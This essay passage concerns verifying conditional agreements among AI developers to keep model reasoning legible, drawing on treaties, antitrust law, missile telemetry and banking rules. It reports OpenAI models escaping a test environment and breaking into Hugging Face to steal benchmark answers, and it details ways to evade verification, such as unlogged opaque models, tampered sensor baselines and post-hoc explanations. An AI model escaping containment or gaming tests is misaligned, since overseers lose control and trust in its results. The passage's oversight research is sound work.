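Treaties have used such triggers, called minimum-participation clauses, for decades. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals in 1986. It met both conditions in time to take effect on 1 January 1989, as planned.

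The threshold assured countries that ratified early that they wouldn't have to cut CFCs while most of the market carried on. It can't explain why every country eventually joined, since it had no further effect after 1989. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives much of the credit to trade measures. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators, so countries still outside lost another market each time one joined. Outsiders that met the limits anyway were exempt. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay for their conversion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

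The Montreal Protocol may have been an easier case than AI. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country took part. The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, therefore stood to gain by complying whatever its rivals did.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. To take effect, it needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which was responsible for 36.1%, refused to ratify in 2001. The treaty then needed Russia, with 17.4%, because the other industrialised countries had only 46.5% between them.

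So Russia could demand large concessions in return for ratifying. Negotiators nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests, and the European Union settled terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization a few months before Russia ratified. Russia could comply easily because its emissions had fallen sharply when Soviet industry collapsed. The protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

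Kyoto's threshold spared the early ratifiers from being bound alone, but it gave outsiders no reason to join and members no reason to comply. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits to meet, which made their ratifications easy to collect but also gave American senators their main objection. The protocol had no trade measures. A country that missed its target had to make deeper cuts in the next period, but it could avoid them by leaving, as Canada announced it would in 2011. A legibility agreement with only a threshold would have the same weaknesses. It would also need something closer to Montreal's trade measures, such as governments refusing to buy AI from developers that stayed out.

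### Promises to relax

AI companies' own safety policies contain conditions too, but most of these bind the developer from the start and let it relax its restrictions if others do not adopt them, so a single careless rival can release it. A developer that promises to restrict itself only if others do stays free until its rivals sign.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause of the second kind. If another developer releases a system with high-risk capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

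That last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. Suppose a rival's safeguards rate 2 out of 10 and OpenAI's rate 8. OpenAI could drop to 3 but not to 2, and so could any other company with the same clause. The least careful developer can therefore give all these companies grounds to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

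Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision in a footnote. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would then acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause when its safeguards fell short. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay only if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition depends on how advanced rivals are rather than how they behave. If every developer adopted it, at most one would ever have to slow down, and in a close race perhaps none would.

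Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It didn't say which organisations or how many, so nobody can tell when the condition is met. The framework comes closer to requiring legibility than the other two documents. It proposes automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first defence against deception, and treats a model that could deceive people despite this monitoring as a higher level of danger. But it doesn't promise to keep that reasoning readable.

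### What the companies promised in 2026

The clearest promise to restrict development if rivals do came from Anthropic in June 2026. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The wording "we expect that we would" is closer to a forecast than a pledge. Anthropic added that a credible pause needs defined conditions for starting and ending it, and an adjudicator, but its own statement specified none of these.

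In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a benchmark, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

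A week later, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the statement asking Washington to help build tools for slowing AI development. By the time Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it had 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. OpenAI had also helped with the wording. But none of the signatories promised to slow down, even conditionally. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had talked to didn't want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option of pausing later. The signatories, who said that competition kept them from acting alone, were therefore asking for the means to make conditional promises.

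*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out a three-step plan. In the first step, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can verify its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The order makes sense for a conditional commitment, because rivals are more likely to sign if evaluators are already in place to report on whether everyone complies.

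Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied in agreement on the same day, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and the White House instead offered the voluntary accord of 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Besides controls and audits, the accord recommends a dedicated safety team and an independent board committee, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The six companies already followed several of these practices, so they gave up little by signing, and no company's signature depended on another's.

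In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He also described steps that Anthropic was taking alone, including a delay in training its next model, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

| Promise | Does it depend on rivals? | Does it concern legibility? |
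|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would slow or pause (June) | Yes, on developers at or near the frontier doing so verifiably | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | Contains no promise | No |
| OpenAI would limit further loss of monitorability (September) | No, but OpenAI may find other evidence of good behaviour | Yes |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators (September) | No | Only if evaluators choose to examine it |
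| White House accord (September) | No | No |
| Anthropic delays training (November) | No | No |

No developer promised to keep its AI legible if its rivals did the same. Pachocki's call for mandatory safety bars came closest, but he was asking for a rule imposed from outside. A conditional promise would be easy to write. For example, OpenAI could promise to keep the opaque serial depth of all its models below 17,000 once Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had promised the same. No open reasoning model had passed that depth when researchers measured them, so the promise might require little change at first.

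Amodei still sees a reason to act alone, because he believes that employees and customers reward good practices and so help them spread. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. In the three-developer example, Alder would no longer need a trigger if such rewards raised its payoff for complying alone from −10 to above 0. Rewards that large seem plausible for embedded evaluators, but much less so for giving up a design that could be several times as efficient.

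### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification.

Felstead points out that the firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties a pause needs in order to work also prove that the competitors had an agreement. The same problem applies to a promise to comply only if rivals do. If three companies each decide separately to stop using opaque designs, there is no agreement to prosecute, but if they sign a document that binds each of them once the other two sign, plaintiffs can use it as evidence of one.

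Courts may not accept safety as a defence. When an association of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

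The degree of risk depends on the design. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, all developers should pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and made the models safe. A failed test triggers the pause, rather than a number of signatures. The paper describes four versions, and Felstead assesses the legal position of each.

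| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers agree together to pause | High, because a court may condemn it outright |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor | Lower, though one company's failure still restricts another's output |
| The law requires developers to pause | Mostly disappears, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

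The third version could suit a legibility rule. Each developer would promise an auditor, rather than its rivals, to stay within a depth limit, and the auditor would announce when enough developers had signed contracts. The rule wouldn't limit sales, so it would look more like a technical standard than a pause. But a standard can also exclude a competitor. A company whose whole advantage lay in latent reasoning could argue that its rivals had drawn up the depth limit to force it out of the market.

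On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through Amodei's essay and the same-day replies to it, and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking for regulation. If a court accepts that an essay and social media posts amount to an agreement, a developer's public promise to comply if its rivals do will be legally dangerous even before anyone signs anything.

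Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because together these could protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Earlier in the year, senators had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

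An exemption may not be the best remedy. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, while many favoured guidance from the agencies. A company could describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. One contributor thought a standard-setting organisation might be enough under existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. A letter would suit a depth limit better than an open-ended promise to slow down, because the companies can describe a depth limit exactly in advance. But it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and only legislation would give companies much certainty.

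### Whose signature is essential?

A company drafting a conditional promise also has to decide whom to name. It can measure parties by size, as the treaties did. Suppose five developers have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the computing power used for frontier AI. A party can block the agreement alone if the others' combined share is below the threshold for it to take effect. With a threshold of two-thirds, none of the five can, because the others always have at least 70%. With a threshold of 90%, each of the four largest can. Nobody had a veto under Kyoto at first, and Russia acquired one only when the United States rejected the treaty.

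A low threshold prevents such bargaining but may leave out a developer whose participation the others need. The two-thirds rule could take effect without the largest of the five, which might then use opaque AI to take the others' customers. A better test is whether the others would prefer a rule without that developer to no rule at all. In the first example Cedar is essential, because Alder and Birch would get −10 each under a rule without it and 0 with no rule. If Cedar were so small that its absence only cut their payoffs from 40 to 35, they should go ahead without it rather than give it a veto. American developers would probably have to apply the same test to their Chinese competitors.

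Shares also go out of date. The Kyoto Protocol's were 15 years old when it took effect, and the ranking of AI developers can change within months. Instead of naming companies, a promise could cover any developer with a model as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, the cutoff that Redwood Research proposed for disclosure. If a newcomer reached that level and refused to sign, the others could be released after 90 days' notice. That would give them time to persuade the newcomer, or to ask a government to, before they went back to opaque designs. But under this rule, any newcomer that reached the cutoff could end the agreement by refusing to sign.

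## How could one party check another's compliance?

Suppose Alder, one of the three developers in the earlier example, announces that its AI acts only on plans people can understand. Birch will keep its own promise only as long as Alder does, so it wants evidence. Alder's announcement contains five claims, and no single method can test them all.

| What Alder is claiming | Evidence that would support it | How mature the method is |
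|---|---|---|
| It has declared all its capable models | Counts of chips and data centres, intelligence, staff who would report a secret project | Works for large sites, but small ones are easy to hide |
| The model in use is the declared one | A signed statement from the chip, or a rerun of past outputs | Reruns work in research tests, but chips aren't secure enough to settle disputes between states |
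| Its design can't support long unreadable reasoning | A calculation of opaque serial depth that outsiders confirm | The calculation exists, but outside confirmation is only a proposal |
| The recorded reasoning belongs to the action taken | Records that Alder can't change later, and reruns of a sample | Researchers have designed or tested the parts separately |
| A person could follow the reasoning | Qualified readers who can predict what the plan will do | No agreed test |

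*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of any AI agreement into similar tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared models produced the outputs attributed to them and have the properties the rule requires, which here would include making plans that people can understand. They must also account for all the work done in known data centres and rule out hidden ones.

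The same researchers describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features built into chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A complete version of any one could in principle be enough. They expect that cheats could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence could offer some assurance with little preparation.

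IAPS proposes a single set of measures that could serve company pledges, domestic laws and treaties, but the parties would probably want different inspectors in each case. Alder and Birch might trust the same auditing firm, while two rival states would each want to examine the evidence themselves.

### Matching the record to the model

Most checks would start from a log that lists each request, the AI's written reasoning and the action that followed. A party could cheat by running an opaque model and having another model write a tidy explanation afterwards. An inspector could detect this by rerunning the declared model on the logged text.

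Rerunning a model may not reproduce its original output, because it chooses tokens partly at random. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) solve this by having the developer share its seed, the number that starts the random sequence. The inspector feeds the whole log to the declared model, reproduces the random draws and checks whether the model would have picked each logged token. If the declared model produced the log, more than 98% of tokens match. The rest differ because the rounding of numbers depends on the hardware and on what else the computer is processing. A 1,000-token log from the declared model should have fewer than about 20 mismatches, while an explanation by some other model should have many more. Checking a log also takes less computing time than generating it, because the model can process all the logged tokens at once.

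Without the seed, an inspector could still compare samples of the model's internal numbers with ones that the developer had stored. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a match would show only that the model could have processed the text. Alder could write whatever reasoning it liked, run the model over it and store the resulting numbers. The shared seed mostly prevents this. The researchers tested for faults such as the use of a lower-precision copy of the model, which they detected almost perfectly from 300 tokens. They didn't test whether a developer could pass off false reasoning as the model's own.

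Even a perfect match shows only that the model wrote the text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reading a model's reasoning always misses some misbehaviour.

The inspector also needs a copy of the model for the rerun, and Alder won't want to hand one over. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes rerunning pieces of the computation in a sealed part of a processor and comparing the results with recorded values. A developer could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the developer did a calculation correctly but doesn't reveal the secret inputs. Such proofs are very slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving one 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

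Two methods reduce the work of proof by sampling. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides a model's computation into chunks and proves a sample of them, for models with up to 70 billion parameters. *IMMACULATE* (2026) audits a sample of requests and requires proof of how far each sampled answer departs from what the declared model would produce, because rounding makes an exact proof infeasible.

Chips could make much of this unnecessary through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of which software and model it has loaded. Baker and colleagues think attestation could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But owners might have to replace many existing chips, and each side would have to trust the manufacturer. A state that suspects a hidden flaw in a rival's chips has no reliable way to rule one out, and nobody can patch a hardware flaw after installation.

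Attestation would identify the model but would not show whether its design permits long unreadable reasoning. To check the design, an inspector in a sealed facility could run the program that calculates opaque serial depth and release only the resulting number. Until someone builds such a facility, outsiders would have to rely on something like interviews with staff about the design, which Redwood Research has proposed.

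### How many records to check

An inspector can't read every log, but checking a random sample can be effective. If 1% of logged actions break the rule, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. For *n* checks, the chance is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share of logged actions that break the rule | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
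| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion actions as for a million. But a developer that cheats rarely is much harder to catch. If Alder uses opaque plans for only its 20 most valuable decisions out of a million, 300 random checks have a 0.6% chance of finding one. The inspector could do better by sampling consequential actions separately. If there are 2,000 consequential actions and they include all 20 violations, the violation rate among them is back to 1% and 300 checks are enough.

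These figures assume that the inspector recognises every violation and never makes a false accusation. Judgements of legibility won't be that reliable. If readers wrongly failed 2% of legible plans, an honest developer would fail about six checks out of 300, while one that broke the rule 1% of the time would fail about nine. Sending every failed plan to a second panel would help. If that panel made mistakes at the same rate, independently of the first, an honest developer would be falsely accused in only about one audit in nine.

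Alder must also be unable to rewrite a record after learning that the inspector has chosen it. It can prove this with a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code. Alder would hand over each record's hash when it created the record. If the inspector later asked for that record, its hash would have to match the one already on file.

### Actions that never reach the log

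Now suppose Alder runs a legible model for a million logged actions and an opaque one for 10,000 actions that it never logs. The inspector could read the entire log and find nothing wrong. The formula applies only to violations in the log, and the chance of catching an unlogged one is zero however large *n* is.

An inspector could sometimes check an AI's log against an independent record. For example, a grid operator's equipment records every switch that opens or closes, so the inspector could ask about any change without a matching plan in the log. Hospitals and banks keep similar records. But an AI that does research inside its developer's own data centre may leave no record that anyone else controls.

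In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting devices on every cable that connects a data centre's chips to the outside world. The devices would hash everything that passes, and the inspector would receive only the hashes. The inspector could later challenge the operator to produce the data behind a hash and show that declared work accounts for it. The researchers calculate that 3,200 random challenges would detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

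The devices would make it hard to get the results of undeclared computing out of the building, but they wouldn't stop the computing itself. Someone would still have to watch the building, since an employee could carry results out on a drive. An opaque AI that designed better models for Alder could also do much of its damage to the agreement without sending anything outside, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest additional taps on the cables between chips. They postpone to a later stage the question of whether declared work follows the rules.

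Electricity use can also reveal undeclared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of a single AI chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle, reading prompts or generating text. Software then raised an alarm whenever the current departed from those patterns. The software detected all 188 episodes of secret model training between bouts of permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

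It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. More seriously, a dishonest operator can tamper with the reference recordings. When Kimpson inserted 90 seconds of training into about 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the system completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no warning that it was failing.

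Cruder measurements reveal less. A power meter for a whole data centre can detect the regular cycle of a training run, but other work with a similar cycle also triggers detection, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much hidden work a power reading alone could miss if an operator did everything possible to disguise it. The worst case was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, because hidden work can use a faster number format. With extra restrictions and the right to rerun declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%.

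All of this helps only a little with legibility, because these sensors are meant to detect undeclared computing, especially training. If Alder replaced a readable model with an opaque one, the chips would still be generating text, and nobody has shown that an inspector could use power readings to tell the two apart.

### Why computing power is easier to count

The most detailed draft treaties on AI limit computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval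 and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The upper limit is low by current standards, since DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train.

Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition would track new chips from the factory, then monitor whether they were running existing models or training new ones.

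Chips suit this kind of accounting because they are expensive, specialised and hard to make, and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and that only three companies make the high-speed memory those chips use. Two inspectors should also agree on a count of the same chips, but they may disagree about whether they understand the same plan, and their answers can depend on their training, their tools and how long they spend on it.

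Counts of AI chips are still incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had located the buildings that house only 15%, though it was looking only for large sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known ones.

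An opaque model could make that search harder. If unreadable reasoning were ten times as efficient as readable reasoning, as the median respondent in the IAPS survey guessed, a developer or state that cheated could do the work of 10,000 chips with 1,000. Those 1,000 chips would draw about one megawatt, well below what satellites can reliably detect.

A developer could also work out a forbidden design on a small scale. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens needs about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, far below the draft treaty's lower threshold. The treaty would also ban research that advances superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Counting chips wouldn't reveal such research, so the treaty relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this ban. A ban on developing latent reasoning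 would have to rely on them too.

### Testing whether a person could follow the plan

Even if the inspector has a complete log and knows that the declared model wrote it, someone still has to decide whether people can understand the plans. The standard tests that the Frontier Model Forum wants would score the clarity, coherence and faithfulness of a model's reasoning, which is less than the rule requires.

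Independent testers could instead take plans at random from the log and check whether qualified engineers can predict their effects. Before the first test, Alder and Birch would have to agree on who counts as qualified, what tools the engineers may use, how long they get and how many correct predictions they need. They would also have to agree on any AI judge, since Birch wouldn't trust one that Alder had built.

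The testers could include a few plans that are known to be incomprehensible. If the engineers reported that they understood those too, the testers could put little trust in their other verdicts. Kimpson recommends the same precaution for the current sensor, which inspectors can test by having the chip do some training and checking whether the alarm goes off.

### What missile treaties required

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missiles. During a test flight, a missile broadcasts readings such as its acceleration and when its stages separate. The other side can pick up these readings, called telemetry, and work out what the missile can do.

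This mattered because the treaties limited missiles' characteristics as well as their numbers. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, signed in 1979) restricted new types of long-range missile. A change of more than 5% in a missile's launch weight or throw-weight (the weight of the warheads and other equipment it delivers) could make it a new type.

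SALT II let each side encrypt its telemetry except where encryption impeded verification. The two governments could easily disagree about when that was the case, and neither had inspectors on the other's territory. When President Reagan abandoned the agreement in 1986, he cited encrypted telemetry as one of the Soviet violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

START I, signed in 1991, was much more specific. It required both countries to broadcast telemetry unencrypted, with limited exceptions, and to exchange recordings after every test flight. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the testing country had 50 days, later extended to 65, to supply the tapes, an explanation of how to decode most of the data and a profile of the missile's acceleration. It also had to demonstrate the playback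 equipment and let the other side acquire it. If a tape was incomplete or unreadable, the recipient had 45 days to complain, and the testing country then had 30 days to explain or send a better copy.

The treaty also protected some secrets. Each country could encrypt data from up to two flights a year of one existing type of missile, but only data about the front section after it had separated. No country could ever encrypt data about how the rocket stages worked.

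A legibility agreement could borrow several of these provisions. It could ban developers from disguising a model's reasoning, set deadlines for handing over logs and make them supply whatever an inspector needs to read or rerun the logs. START I also had a way to authenticate recordings. If a warhead recorded data while radio signals were blocked during its descent, it had to broadcast other readings before and after, where possible, so that the other side could check the recording against them. Inspectors could similarly check an AI's logs against hashes taken from a data centre's cables.

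AI plans are also harder to check than missile tests for other reasons. Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch, so neither country could easily leave a test out of its records, whereas an AI can work unnoticed inside an ordinary building. Physical laws tie a missile's acceleration to its thrust and weight, but nothing comparable ties a model's written reasoning to the calculations behind its action. Countries also test a limited number of missiles each year, while an AI may take millions of actions a day.

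The later New START treaty dropped the limits on throw-weight, but a dispute over telemetry still delayed the negotiations, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported at the time. The US State Department explained in *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010) that verifying compliance no longer required telemetry, although the two countries would still exchange some. AI negotiators could similarly choose to limit only opaque serial depth. Inspectors would then need far fewer of a developer's logs than if every plan had to be legible.

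### Keeping reasoning secret from rivals

A model's reasoning can be more useful to a competitor than a missile's telemetry, because the competitor can train its own model on that reasoning. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding its first reasoning model's raw chain of thought. Developers have become warier since US agencies accused Chinese companies in September 2026 of copying American models by training on their reasoning. Reasoning logs may also contain customers' private data or military plans.

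Sealed computers could do much of the checking by rerunning a sample of logs, comparing hashes and calculating a model's depth, then releasing the results without the text. But if the rule requires that a person can follow the plan, a person has to read it. An agreement could limit exposure by having readers from a neutral organisation work in a closed room without phones or copies. Three hundred logs would be much less useful to a competitor than a large collection, though leaks could add up if audits were frequent.

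Outsiders still get little access to raw reasoning. Apollo Research, for example, had only two days of access to Astra's. After OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked for the logs. On 2 September, Representative Casar's office (2026) published a letter complaining that OpenAI had "failed to release the logs". A week later, Senator Blumenthal asked what OpenAI had done to find out whether Astra's recurrent design would affect oversight and record-keeping (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). An agreement specifying which logs a developer must produce, to whom and by when would make such disputes less likely.

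### Relying on staff

Until the technical methods improve, rivals would have to rely heavily on employees who know what their company is building. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new hardware, and staff can describe a secret design that no sensor would detect. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

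Suppose 50 people know that Alder is secretly using an opaque design, and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97<sup>50</sup>, or 78%. If they become more afraid of losing their jobs and each person's chance of reporting falls to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 40%. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten employees know, the chance is 26% even at the original 3% rate.

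A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how fragile this source of evidence can be. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to track monitorability. OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that the three handled sensitive information outside company procedures and broke its trust (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

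Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. One of them, Korbak, wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni worked across companies on OpenAI's commitments to preserve monitorability and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that how OpenAI had communicated about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but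 gave no further details.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and that uncertainty alone may make other employees more cautious. Staff who deal with evaluators need clearer rules about what they may share if OpenAI is right, and protection from their employer if the researchers are right. An agreement between rivals could provide both by naming the staff who may speak to inspectors, listing the information they can give and requiring an independent review before a company dismisses any of them.

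## What do the Basel accords show about rivals accepting costly safety rules?

Banks have operated under a shared safety rule for decades, although it costs them money and their rivals would profit by ignoring it. Since 1988 the Basel accords, negotiated by bank supervisors in Basel, Switzerland, have set minimum capital for international banks. Capital is roughly the money that belongs to a bank's shareholders rather than its depositors and lenders, and it absorbs losses first. The accords aren't treaties, and nobody can fine a country for ignoring them, but more than 100 countries had put the first one into effect by the late 1990s, according to Quillin, who studied its negotiation.

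### What capital costs a bank

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and makes a profit of $1 billion a year. In the second column below, shareholders have put in twice as much money as in the first, but the profit is the same.

| | 4% capital | 8% capital |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed from depositors and others | $96 billion | $92 billion |
| Capital | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| Yearly return on capital | 25% | 12.5% |
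| Capital left if the bank loses $5 billion on its loans | None, and it owes $1 billion more than it has | $3 billion |

The real gap is a little smaller because the bank with more capital borrows $4 billion less. At 5% interest, that saves it $0.2 billion a year and raises its return to 15%. Its shareholders may also accept a lower return because they are taking less risk. But governments usually rescue depositors, so a bank with little capital can still borrow cheaply. Oatley explains in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* that this safety net encourages banks to take extra risks, because they keep the gains while society bears much of the loss.

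To get back to 25%, the safer bank would have to earn another $0.8 billion, or about 0.8 percentage points more interest on every loan. A foreign bank with 4% capital could undercut it. Herring (2017) recounts in *International Coordination of Financial Supervision* that when countries raised their requirements alone, their international banks lost market share to foreign ones. Supervisors therefore had to choose between making their banks safer and helping them keep their customers. Kapstein (1989) named this problem in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*.

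### The road to 1988

Bank supervisors from 12 countries formed the Basel Committee in response to the closure of a fairly small German bank, Bankhaus Herstatt. German authorities closed it on 26 June 1974 at the end of the German working day, when it was still morning in New York. Other banks had sold Herstatt $620 million worth of European and Asian currencies and never received the dollars they were owed. Trading between the dollar and the Deutsche mark nearly stopped for several weeks. The committee first met in February 1975. Most of the supervisors had never met their foreign counterparts before, and they spent the early years settling who should supervise which bank.

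The pressure for a capital rule came from the Latin American debt crisis of the 1980s. The nine largest American banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil 140% of their capital, and all three countries became unable to service their debts. The US government wanted the International Monetary Fund to lend to the debtors, but the fund needed 47% more money, including $8.4 billion from the United States. Congress agreed to pay on condition that American banks held more capital. The banks objected that they were already losing business to foreign banks, especially Japanese ones, so Congress linked the higher requirements to an international agreement.

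The Basel Committee couldn't agree on a common capital standard until Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Robin Leigh-Pemberton, governor of the Bank of England, worked out a joint American and British one, published in January 1987. New York and London were the centres of international banking. If the two countries applied their standard to foreign banks there, Japanese and German banks would have to meet a rule their own governments hadn't helped to write. By December 1987 the committee had a common proposal. The central bank governors approved it in July 1988 and gave banks until the end of 1992 to comply.

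### Shared fear, or a way to hurt Japanese banks?

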